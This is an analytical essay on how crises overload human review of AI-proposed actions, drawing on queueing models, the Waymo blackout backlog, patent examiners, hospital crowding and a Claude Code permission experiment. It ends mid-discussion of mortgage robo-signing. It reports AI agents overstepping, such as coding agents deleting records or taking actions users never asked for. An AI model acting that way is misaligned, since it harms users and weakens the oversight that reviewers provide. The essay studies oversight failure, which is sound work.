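# Human Review of AI Decisions When a Crisis Multiplies Them

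## More decisions and less time for each: how a review queue overloads

The first half of the argument rests on three claims. In a crisis, an AI system makes more proposals, which are recommended actions that take effect only after a person approves them. Reviewers' time does not increase to match. Each proposal therefore gets a shorter review or waits longer. The third claim follows almost entirely from the first two, so most of the doubt is about those. An institution that plans early enough can make either of them false, by keeping the number of proposals from rising or by adding enough reviewer time.

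### Where the extra proposals come from

A crisis can fill a review queue simply by producing more cases. This happened at US unemployment offices in spring 2020, when new claims rose from a few hundred thousand a week to several million for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI systems also add to the queue by making requests easier to write. An analyst who wants approval for an action has to write the request, and the hour this takes limits how many requests a reviewer sees. An AI system can write the next one with almost no effort. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, collects evidence of the effect from fields where anyone may submit. Researchers who took up large language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press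 linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, though a single month of filings could have other causes. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Software maintainers face a similar rise in reports of flaws that AI tools have found. None of these cases was a crisis, but the effort of writing a request, which used to limit how many were submitted, is disappearing.

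A count of proposals also understates the work. Naito defines the load on reviewers as volume multiplied by the time each item needs, and gives the example of two patent applications that each count as one submission, though one has three claims and ten pages and the other has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. If a crisis brings proposals that are more unusual as well as more numerous, each takes longer to review and the load grows faster than the queue.

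A large disturbance also causes all the systems that feed a reviewer to send more decisions at the same time. On an ordinary day, these systems have little to do with each other, so one tends to be busy while another is quiet.

Chemical plant operators have known this problem for decades as alarm flood. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent the next five hours trying to steady the plant. A control valve had shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to the 1997 report by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems,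 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as its example of a rate that one operator cannot manage, and the Milford Haven operators averaged about 125 each over the same length of time.

Most of those alarms were accurate but largely redundant, because a few underlying faults had pushed hundreds of readings out of range. An operator who had found the closed valve could have ignored most of the other alarms. The valve was harder to find because the plant had 2,040 alarms and its designers had marked 87% of them as high priority. An alarm signals that something is wrong, and the operator must decide what to do about it, whereas a reviewer gets a ready-made action and a button to approve it. A reviewer can therefore clear a flood of proposals just by pressing the button, while an operator still has to work out how to stop a liquid level from rising.

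A case closer to AI review came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that night, and the outage "created a concentrated spike in these requests" that led to a backlog. The cars idled while they waited for a response. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) counted more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, including at least 63 that people had to retrieve by hand, and reported that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

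Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That seems to be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help in the same minute. If all 1,500 stalled cars in San Francisco had held an open request at the same moment, and every agent in the world had dropped all other work, each agent would have had 21 cars waiting. The real peak was surely lower, since the cars did not all stall together. But the ratio had been set for independent events, and the blackout caused all 1,500 stalls.

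The fourth source is the review itself. A wrong proposal that gets through does damage that somebody has to repair, for example by reversing a payment, answering a complaint or investigating an incident. Often that person is the same reviewer or a colleague from the same small group. In *Queue & AI*, the mathematicians Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) write the human time that one AI-drafted task consumes as *r* + *MR*, where *r* is the time spent on checking, *M* is 1 if an error escapes and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the time spent on repairs after an escape. Hurried checking saves time immediately but makes errors more likely to escape, and the resulting repairs may come while the crisis is still on.

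### Ten reviewers and 400 proposals an hour

A small example puts numbers on all this. The figures are invented, and they are simple enough that anyone can swap in others.

Ten reviewers each need 6 minutes for a full review, one deep enough to catch the share of errors that the institution counts on. Together they can complete 100 full reviews an hour. They receive 70 proposals an hour in calm periods, but 400 an hour during a crisis that lasts eight hours.

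Suppose the reviewers don't shorten their reviews. Each hour 300 proposals join the backlog, and after eight hours 2,400 are waiting. After the crisis, the reviewers can handle only 30 proposals an hour beyond the usual 70, so the backlog takes 80 hours to clear, ten times as long as the crisis. If they work in order of arrival, the last proposal of the crisis waits 24 hours and the average one waits 12.

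Or suppose they keep up. Then 600 minutes spread over 400 proposals gives each one 90 seconds.

How many errors get through a 90-second review depends on how many proposals are wrong and how quickly reviewers find errors. Suppose one proposal in ten is high-risk, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and the other nine have a 1% chance each, so that 2.9% are wrong overall. Assume also that the detection rate, the share of wrong proposals that review catches, is 1 − exp(−*kt*), where *t* is the number of minutes spent. On this curve, each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If 6 minutes catches 80% of wrong proposals, *k* is 0.268 and 90 seconds catches 33%.

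In calm periods, about 2 wrong proposals arrive each hour and reviewers miss a fifth of them, or 0.4 an hour. In the crisis, 11.6 arrive each hour and reviewers miss two thirds, or 7.8 an hour. Volume rises 5.7-fold, but missed errors rise 19-fold because reviewers are also 3.3 times as likely to miss each wrong proposal. Over the eight hours, they miss 62 errors, compared with 3 in eight calm hours. If they had let the queue grow and given every proposal its full 6 minutes, they would have missed about 19 of the crisis's errors, but proposals would have faced those day-long waits.

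The curve is the weakest part of the example because it is an assumption about how well people review with less time. The table varies only the catch rate for shorter reviews and keeps everything else fixed, including the 80% catch rate at 6 minutes.

| How detection depends on time | Caught in 90 seconds | Missed per hour | Multiple of the calm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reviews catch as much as full ones | 80% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
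| Same type of curve, but 10% of errors escape any review | 38% | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| The curve in the example | 33% | 7.8 | 19.1 |
| Detection rises in proportion to time | 20% | 9.3 | 22.9 |
| Nothing caught until two minutes of reading in | 0% | 11.6 | 28.6 |

The first and last rows are bounds. If a shorter review catches no more errors than a longer one, missed errors rise at least 5.7-fold and at most 28.6-fold, whatever the true curve. The rows near the top of the table assume that experienced reviewers see most problems at a glance, while those near the bottom assume that a reviewer must first understand the case, which seems the better guess for unfamiliar cases. The second row uses the form from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which reviewers never find some errors, however long they look.

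Most of the other assumptions make the reviewers' results look better than they would be in practice. The example assumes that reviewers never tire or take breaks, and that the share of wrong proposals stays at 2.9% even though the situation is new to the AI system too. If that share doubled in the crisis, the misses would double again, to more than 15 an hour. The example also leaves out the harm from rejecting good proposals, which can be severe in an emergency. However, it makes the results look worse by assuming that reviewers split their time evenly, as if they had no idea which proposals were dangerous.

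Repairing missed errors adds to the overload. Suppose each missed error takes half an hour of the same ten people's time, and the repairs fall due during the crisis. On a calm day, repairs take 12 of every 600 reviewer-minutes. In the crisis, 7.8 misses an hour would take almost 4 of every 10 reviewer-hours, leaving less time for checking, so more errors would get through and need repair. This levels off at about 48 seconds per proposal and 9.4 missed errors an hour. If each repair takes a full hour, it never levels off, and the repairs exceed the team's capacity even if the reviewers approve everything unread.

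### Utilisation and the waiting-time formula

Whether a review queue overloads depends on its utilisation, usually written ρ, which is the review load divided by the review capacity. The ten reviewers run at a utilisation of 0.7 in calm periods and 4 in the crisis. At 1 or above, work arrives at least as fast as the reviewers can finish it, and the average wait grows without limit.

Trouble starts well before 1. For a queue with random arrivals and a single server, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait before service begins:

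wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average service time

The first factor measures congestion, and the second measures how much the tasks vary in length. In the second, *c*² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its average. *c*² is 0 when every task takes the same time and grows when a few tasks take far longer than the rest.

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the formula to a whole review team by treating the team as one fast server. Treated that way, the ten reviewers finish a proposal every 36 seconds. With *c*² equal to 1, a proposal waits 1.4 minutes on average when 70 arrive in an hour, 5.4 minutes when 90 arrive, and 59 minutes when 99 arrive. The last step adds a tenth to the volume and multiplies the wait elevenfold. (The shortcut overstates waits when the team has slack, since a real proposal could go to any of several idle people. Near capacity the difference almost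 vanishes.)

A manager who watches the queue gets very little warning before it overloads. At 90% utilisation, the team looks efficient and the waits look tolerable, but only 15% more volume would give the team more cases than it can review.

The formula assumes that arrivals are random but not clustered, which is the first assumption to fail in a crisis. Kingman's approximation relaxes it by replacing the 1 in the second factor with a measure of how bursty the arrivals are. A burstiness of 5 would triple the wait at 90 proposals an hour, from 5.4 minutes to 16, with no change in the hourly total. Burstiness leaves the breaking point at ρ = 1 but lengthens the waits as the queue approaches it.

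### Why a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long

Up to here the reviewers have hurried because the numbers forced them to. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same behaviour from a reviewer who is free to choose and chooses well. Their reviewer glances at an AI draft, notices warning signs such as vague citations or a missing calculation, and forms an estimate π of the probability that the draft contains an error. Checking lowers the risk but uses time that every other task in the queue is waiting for. They call the cost of that delay θ. The best policy is then to check a draft only if

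π > θ / (κ*K*)

where *K* is the loss from an escaped error and κ is the reviewer's skill, the rate at which checking removes risk. Drafts below the threshold go through without scrutiny. Drafts above it get an amount of time that grows with the logarithm of κ*K*π/θ, so a higher θ shortens those reviews as well.

The threshold θ depends on the length of the queue. An extra minute of checking delays everyone who is waiting, so it does more harm when the queue is long. Congestion therefore raises the threshold, so more drafts pass unread and reviewers spend less time on the ones they do read. Psychologists have described people growing complacent about automation when they are busy. The model produces behaviour that looks the same from outside, even though its reviewers are neither lazy nor biased.

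In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's computed examples, drafts become riskier on average while arrivals stay constant. The error probability above which a draft gets checked rises from 0.11 to 0.33, so a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong is checked in the easier environment but not in the harder one. The team's utilisation is only 0.50 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so the threshold rises even in a queue that most managers would call healthy. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that real workloads often get busier and riskier at the same time, and that both changes would raise the threshold, but they leave that case for later work.

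A reviewer who spends more time on high-risk proposals does better than one who gives every proposal 90 seconds. Suppose the ten reviewers could perfectly identify the tenth of proposals that were high-risk. The best split of their 600 minutes would give each of those about eleven and a half minutes and each of the others 23 seconds. Missed errors would fall from 7.8 an hour to 3.6. That is still nine times the calm rate, and nine tenths of the remaining misses would be among the proposals that got 23 seconds. Those misses would be harmless only if "low-risk" meant low harm as well as low probability, and the model uses a single *K* for every error.

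Calling the rule rational assumes that the team bears the harm from both delays and errors and weighs the two correctly. For a given θ, doubling *K*, the weight on an error, halves the threshold. An institution whose errors kill people should have a very large *K*, so its reviewers should keep checking deep into a surge and let the queue grow. If they stop checking anyway, a likely explanation is that delays affect them personally, because a supervisor asks where the approvals are, while errors harm someone else.

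The idea predates generative AI. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied a service provider who runs a series of imperfect tests to determine which of two types each customer is. The provider should keep testing while their estimate of the probability that the customer is a given type lies within a certain interval, say 10% to 90% (the numbers are only illustrative). As the queue lengthens, the interval should shrink, so that 75% becomes sure enough. It should shrink further when the two types are hard to tell apart from the outset, so the most doubtful cases lose testing time too. Sometimes the provider should settle on a diagnosis that the test results contradict. These effects occur only when there is a queue.

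*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested such a model in the laboratory and found that people respond to congestion, but less than they should. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and another test would have added little delay, and too late when the queue was long. As a result, they were less accurate and caused more delay than if they had followed the best policy.

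That result suggests that people under load don't always drop their standards at once. When they set their own pace, some keep checking and let the queue grow. This changes when someone else sets the time limit. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid. So whether an overloaded queue produces delay or shallow approval seems to depend a good deal on who controls the time for each review and what happens to a proposal while it waits. In San Francisco, a car whose request went unanswered stayed stopped in the road, so the overload caused a delay that was visible to everyone stuck behind it. If the cars had driven on after ten seconds without an answer, the same shortage of reviewers might have gone unnoticed.

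### Can the institution keep the queue short?

Volume is partly a choice, which is the best reason to doubt the first claim. Somebody decided when a Waymo car should send a confirmation request. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the general point with two imaginary gates for an AI agent's actions, one of which sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other five hundred. The second gate provides worse oversight even though it sends more actions for review, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is tired and used to clicking yes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that institutions set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in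 advance, and that a system that exceeds it slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more people. Naito is pessimistic about patents and peer review but exempts hospitals where a fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the volume there depends on the caseload, which the hospital controls.

All this is right, and it means the first claim describes a tendency, not a law. A crisis multiplies proposals unless someone has prevented this in advance, and the people who do that planning tend to consider one alarm or one request at a time. Each of the 2,040 alarms at Milford Haven presumably had a reason. Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

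How an institution reduces the volume also matters. Waymo decided to tell its cars about regional outages so that at dark signals "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," as its product director Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). That shortens the queue by removing the person from the decision. It may well be the correct call, given 7,000 crossings and a plain rule for dark signals. Some of the requests may never have needed a person. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that, without an expert's review of each stop, it cannot say for certain that remote help was necessary in every case. But an institution that had promised a human in the loop for those decisions would now be keeping that promise for fewer of them.

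A second objection is that AI can reduce work as well as create it. It can summarise the case, run the routine checks and draft the repair. In the ten-reviewer example, a tool that halved the time for a full review without lowering the detection rate would double capacity to 200 an hour. The crisis backlog would fall from 2,400 to 1,600, and the time to clear it afterwards would fall from 80 hours to about 12, because the team would have 130 spare reviews an hour instead of 30. Moderate gains in speed therefore greatly shorten the recovery, but during the surge utilisation would still be 2, meaning that cases would arrive twice as fast as the team could review them.

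Bartolucci and Vivo give the exact conditions under which AI stabilises an overloaded queue. Checking and expected repairs together must take less time than a person would need to do the task unaided, and a large enough share of tasks must go through the AI. In their example, a manual task takes an hour. An AI-drafted task takes half an hour to check, and 15% come back for lengthy repairs, which brings the average total to 0.85 hours. At 10% over capacity, at least 61% of tasks would have to go through the AI to stop the queue from growing. Beyond about 18% over capacity, the queue would grow even if every task went through the AI.

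In the same illustration, the AI route makes people wait longer than the manual one at half load, 42 minutes against 33. It uses less human time per task, but the occasional long repair blocks everyone behind it. The saving in average time outweighs these delays only when arrivals pass about 76% of manual capacity, and the advantage is clear close to saturation. AI assistance therefore helps most when the team is under pressure. A fourfold surge, however, requires human time per proposal, including repairs, to fall below a quarter of what it was. A queue can also look stable because its work has moved elsewhere. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that repairs are easy to leave out of the calculation, because escaped errors often land on customers, auditors or another department.

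The last and most practical objection is that surges end, and a queue exists to absorb them. If reviewers keep to full reviews and work in order, the longest wait is (ρ − 1) times the length of the surge, where ρ is the utilisation. At a utilisation of 4, the last proposal waits half an hour after a ten-minute surge and three hours after a one-hour surge. At 1.3, the longest wait is only 2 hours and 24 minutes even if the surge lasts eight hours. Many surges are like this last example, and an institution that can accept such delays does not need to hurry its reviewers.

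Some of the backlog may also become outdated. By the time a reviewer reaches a proposal from yesterday morning, events may have made it irrelevant, and the reviewer can remove it in seconds. But delays can also add to the backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo note that people who wait too long for a service sometimes give up and sometimes call again, and an AI agent that resubmits every unanswered request would lengthen the queue it is waiting in. Which effect is larger depends on how the engineers have set the agent's retries.

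Waiting for review fails when a proposal concerns something urgent, such as an ambulance route, a spreading intrusion in a computer network, or a payment that leaves the country in an hour. It also fails if an action takes effect provisionally and the review comes after the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without added harm. The average wait of 12 hours for the ten reviewers would be too long for most of the decisions that a crisis makes urgent.

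## What reviewers miss when they have less time

The fourth claim is that reviewers who have less time for each proposal catch fewer of the wrong ones. The ten-reviewer example assumed this, using a curve that linked minutes spent to errors caught. Evidence about real people comes from patent examiners, hospital wards, and users of coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer.

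Busy reviewers can miss errors for three reasons that are easy to confuse. They may have too little time for each proposal. They may have seen so many harmless proposals in a row that they have stopped reading. Or errors may be so rare that they no longer expect to find one. Extra reviewers would give each proposal more time, and shorter shifts would shorten the runs of harmless proposals, but neither would help reviewers who no longer expect errors. A crisis may reduce this last problem while it worsens the other two. If an AI system makes more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, reviewers will see errors more often and may start looking for them again.

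### Patent examiners with half the hours

Examiners at the US Patent Office get 10 to 15% less time per application with each promotion. An examiner at GS-7, a junior pay grade, gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence. After promotion to GS-14, the same examiner gets 23.4 hours. The office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who cannot set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent, which makes approval more likely when time runs out.

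Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to separate the effect of time from other differences between examiners. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't simply receive better ones. As the hours allotted per application fell by about half, an examiner's grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the sample and the statistical controls. The average grant rate was 68%.

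Examiners cut back most on the slow work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner has to piece together several earlier inventions and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. The proportion of rejections on this ground fell by about 4 percentage points, against an average of 45%. The share of the earlier patents and publications cited in a granted patent that came from the examiner, a rough measure of how hard examiners searched, also fell by 4 points, against an average of 55%. Rejecting an invention because it is useless, or of a kind the law doesn't protect, requires no such search, and these rejections did not decline.

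Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether owners paid the fees to keep their patents in force, so we can only infer that the extra patents were invalid. Owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight, if the examiner had been at GS-14 rather than GS-7. But owners may also abandon a valid patent because it is commercially worthless, and the eight-year figure looks too large to be due to the extra patents alone. On the largest estimate, an examiner would go from granting about 54% of applications to about 73%, so roughly a quarter of the patents granted at the senior grade are extra. Even if owners had abandoned all of those, renewals would have fallen by only 26 points, so something else must have changed as well.

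Grant rates rose even at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. Supervision is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, although examiners in the top grades can sign off on decisions without a senior colleague. Rates jumped at each promotion and then tended to drift down over the examiner's years at the new grade. To produce that pattern, supervisors would have had to relax suddenly and then slowly tighten up again. More likely, examiners gradually learned to work within the shorter time, and reviewers in a crisis would not have years to do the same.

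This study isolates the effect of time from the other two causes. Grounds for rejection were not rare, since 72% of applications received at least one rejection for obviousness, and a promotion does not change the mix of applications. Halving the hours removed between a fifth and two fifths of rejections. The assumed curve in the ten-reviewer example gives 31% fewer catches for the same cut, which falls within that range, so the curve is at least plausible. But the crisis in that example cut review time by three quarters, more than any of these promotions did.

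### One dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones

The most direct test on AI proposals used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

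Only 143 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model reads each action and blocks those it judges risky. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

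People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Subtlety cannot explain the misses, because the commands were obviously dangerous. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain them either, since Anthropic mentions no deadline. This makes the experiment the best evidence on long runs of proposals, but it has two weaknesses. First, each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless Anthropic chose the command's position at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Second, a long run of harmless prompts also teaches people that dangerous ones are rare. The detection rate would look the same whether testers were tired of reading by the fiftieth prompt or had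 reasonably concluded that nothing bad was coming.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code and would lose nothing if a command destroyed it, so they may have cared less than a developer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

Anthropic also had a stake in the result. The post that reported the experiment announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several subscription plans a week later, and a poor score for manual review helped to justify the change. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favorable to the product. It reported a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and said that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".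 The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) believed the main finding and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode let through, and wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim about its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

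Records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in the earlier post. That rate would be right if only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, and most requests probably are routine. But users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes at the start of a task, takes longer to read, and determines whether users get what they wanted. Any of these differences could explain why users give plans their attention.

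Many users have stopped answering permission prompts, even on ordinary working days. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The company also had another model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. The model found serious harm, comparable to deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

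### When errors are common

If rarity were the main cause, people should do much better when bad proposals are frequent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes close to testing this in a small experiment. People without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-four participants had to approve or deny every action.

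The 34 reviewers blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They took an average of 142 seconds for the whole set, or about 8 seconds per decision, so a short review can still be useful. Thirty of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Without that action, the detection rate would be 68%.

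The difference between this 60% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment may not be due to rarity, because almost everything else differed too. The run was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and judging whether to buy a $25 lounge pass takes no technical knowledge.

A comparison within Yan's experiment is more useful. For another 44 participants, an automated filter approved eight of the necessary actions, so seven of the ten prompts they saw were for unrequested ones. This group should have caught more if people look harder when errors are common, but they blocked 54%, slightly fewer than the group who saw everything. Raising the share of bad proposals from 39% to 70% therefore did not visibly improve detection. Both shares are far higher than most reviewers encounter, so the result doesn't show what happens when the share falls to one in fifty or one in a thousand.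 None of these studies isolates the effect of errors being rare, which would matter most for a system that is usually right.

### Developers on deadlines and too many requests

Interviews show more clearly why people stop reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and said "I'm not going to read anything"; he or she planned to test the finished program and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

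A third developer said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The developer had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring once the requests all began to look alike. For this developer, at least, the number and sameness of the requests weakened review even without a deadline.

Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. About 42% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited time.

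These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people are poor judges of what they have overlooked. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but the testers who approved a dangerous command might well have said the same.

Public accounts of accidents point to another problem that extra time would not fix. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. More time with the prompt would not help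 a user who did not open the script. The study included only cases that had gone wrong or exposed a flaw, so its counts cannot show how often review works.

### Was there much checking to lose?

Anthropic's figures raise the objection that people who catch only 17% of dangerous commands near the start of a session provide little oversight even before they tire, so a crisis can't reduce it much. Out of every 100 dangerous commands, 83 would get through early in a session and 95 late in it, an increase of only 14%. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example had started by catching 17% of errors and fallen to 5%, the surge would have multiplied missed errors by 6.5, with volume alone accounting for a factor of 5.7. In the original example, where reviewers began by catching 80%, missed errors rose 19-fold.

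The objection is correct for an institution whose reviewers behave like those testers. Such an institution's main problem is its everyday review, and hiring more people to click through prompts in an emergency would achieve very little. It needs to know its ordinary detection rate before it plans for a surge.

But the 17% figure doesn't apply to human review in general. In Yan's experiment, people with no technical training blocked 60% of unrequested actions. Patent examiners, who spend an average of 19 hours on each application, turn down about a third of them. The testers also may not have been fresh, since professionals who approve such prompts all day at work could easily have brought the habit with them. The early figure would then already include the effects of months of fatigue.

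The argument about crises is therefore strongest where ordinary review is good, because reviewers who normally catch many errors can miss many more when their time is cut. Where ordinary review is poor, a surge still multiplies the harm, but mainly because more errors reach reviewers who were already missing most of them.

### Gradual decline or sudden threshold

The patent data show a steady change, not the sudden failure past a certain load that is sometimes claimed. In the estimate with the largest total effect, each of the six promotions added between 2.6 and 3.8 points to the grant rate. Anthropic's early and late figures cannot show whether detection fell steadily or suddenly in between.

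The pattern in hospitals seems different. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, studied 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. All had one of six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers used the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far to estimate the risk of death. They measured occupancy against the department's fullest night in the data, because official bed numbers are unreliable.

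Kuntz and colleagues found that occupancy had no statistically significant effect on deaths below 92.5%, but that the risk climbed steeply above that level. About 17% of patients experienced occupancy above it, and 541 of them died. Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of those deaths, or one in seven, to crowding. A model with a threshold fitted the data significantly better than a straight line, and the best fit had only one change of slope even when they allowed for as many as nine.

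They call this a tipping point, but in their model deaths start to rise with crowding once a department passes 92.5% occupancy, rather than jumping at that level. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold runs from 88.9% to 96.0%, and the threshold probably varies between hospitals. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports a later University of Basel study in which smaller hospitals reached their limit at much lower occupancy.

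Kuntz and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to slack in the hospital. As a department fills, managers can call in extra staff and cancel planned admissions, and nurses and doctors work harder. Once these options run out, staff begin to cut corners, and stress makes them more prone to error. This can reconcile the hospital and patent results. Each person's checking may get steadily worse as they have less time, while the institution's results hold up until it runs out of ways to protect that time. A manager looking only at moderately busy days would find no harm and might conclude that the staff could handle more.

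The hospital study measures the total effect of load, but it has no daily staffing records, so it cannot show whether nurses had less time per patient, were more tired, or were absent more often. Crowded departments may also contain sicker patients, because doctors send the healthier ones home early to free up beds. Two statistical corrections for this put the threshold at 92.5% and 92.4%. The analogy is also limited because ward staff provide care themselves, while a reviewer mostly decides whether to let something proceed.

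None of these studies took place during a crisis. The patent examiners had years to get used to having less time, and the testers faced no emergency. The hospital peaks were real but occurred in two fairly ordinary years. In a crisis, the stakes rise along with the workload, which might make reviewers more attentive for the first few hours or tire them sooner. Researchers could test this by measuring a team's detection rate at its normal pace, then quadrupling the number of proposals under realistic stakes while keeping the share of wrong ones constant.

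## When approval becomes a rubber stamp, and how to tell

The argument's last claim is that reviewers keep approving proposals after they stop checking them. This is hard to see from the records because the log shows a name and a decision whether the reviewer read the proposal carefully or not at all.

An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the proposal was wrong. Nobody can tell this from a single approval, since the reviewer saw only one version of the proposal. Over many proposals, however, a reviewer who is rubber-stamping refuses wrong proposals no more often than sound ones. The gap between the two refusal rates measures how much the review adds. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action refused 60% of the wrong ones and 6% of the sound ones, a gap of 54 percentage points.

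The usual warning signs, such as a high approval rate, don't show whether a reviewer can tell wrong proposals from right ones. An approval rate of 97%, like that of Claude Code's users, can come from careful review or from none. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. One reviewer reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Another refuses 30 at random without reading any, and on average catches about one of the wrong ones. Both approve 97%. A high refusal rate doesn't prove careful review either, since someone who refuses everything catches every error but also refuses every right proposal.

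The speed of a review can also mislead. A few seconds are enough to see that a payment matches an invoice, so the "20 seconds" per target in testimony about Gaza is hard to interpret without knowing what the officer had to check. A reviewer may also check properly for one type of error and not at all for another, as happened in American mortgage lending.

### Four hundred documents a day

After the US housing market collapsed, lenders sought to repossess millions of homes. In about half the states, they had to go through a court. They often asked the judge to skip a trial and rule based on an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who claimed to know the facts of the loan. The press called the mass signing of these affidavits "robo-signing".

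In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month for GMAC Mortgage, and possibly 10,000 the previous December. About 400 requests arrived each day. He compared the amounts owed in each affidavit with GMAC's computer records, and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the attached copies of the loan papers, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything else in the affidavits was true. He signed without a notary present, and his staff took the affidavits to one afterward.

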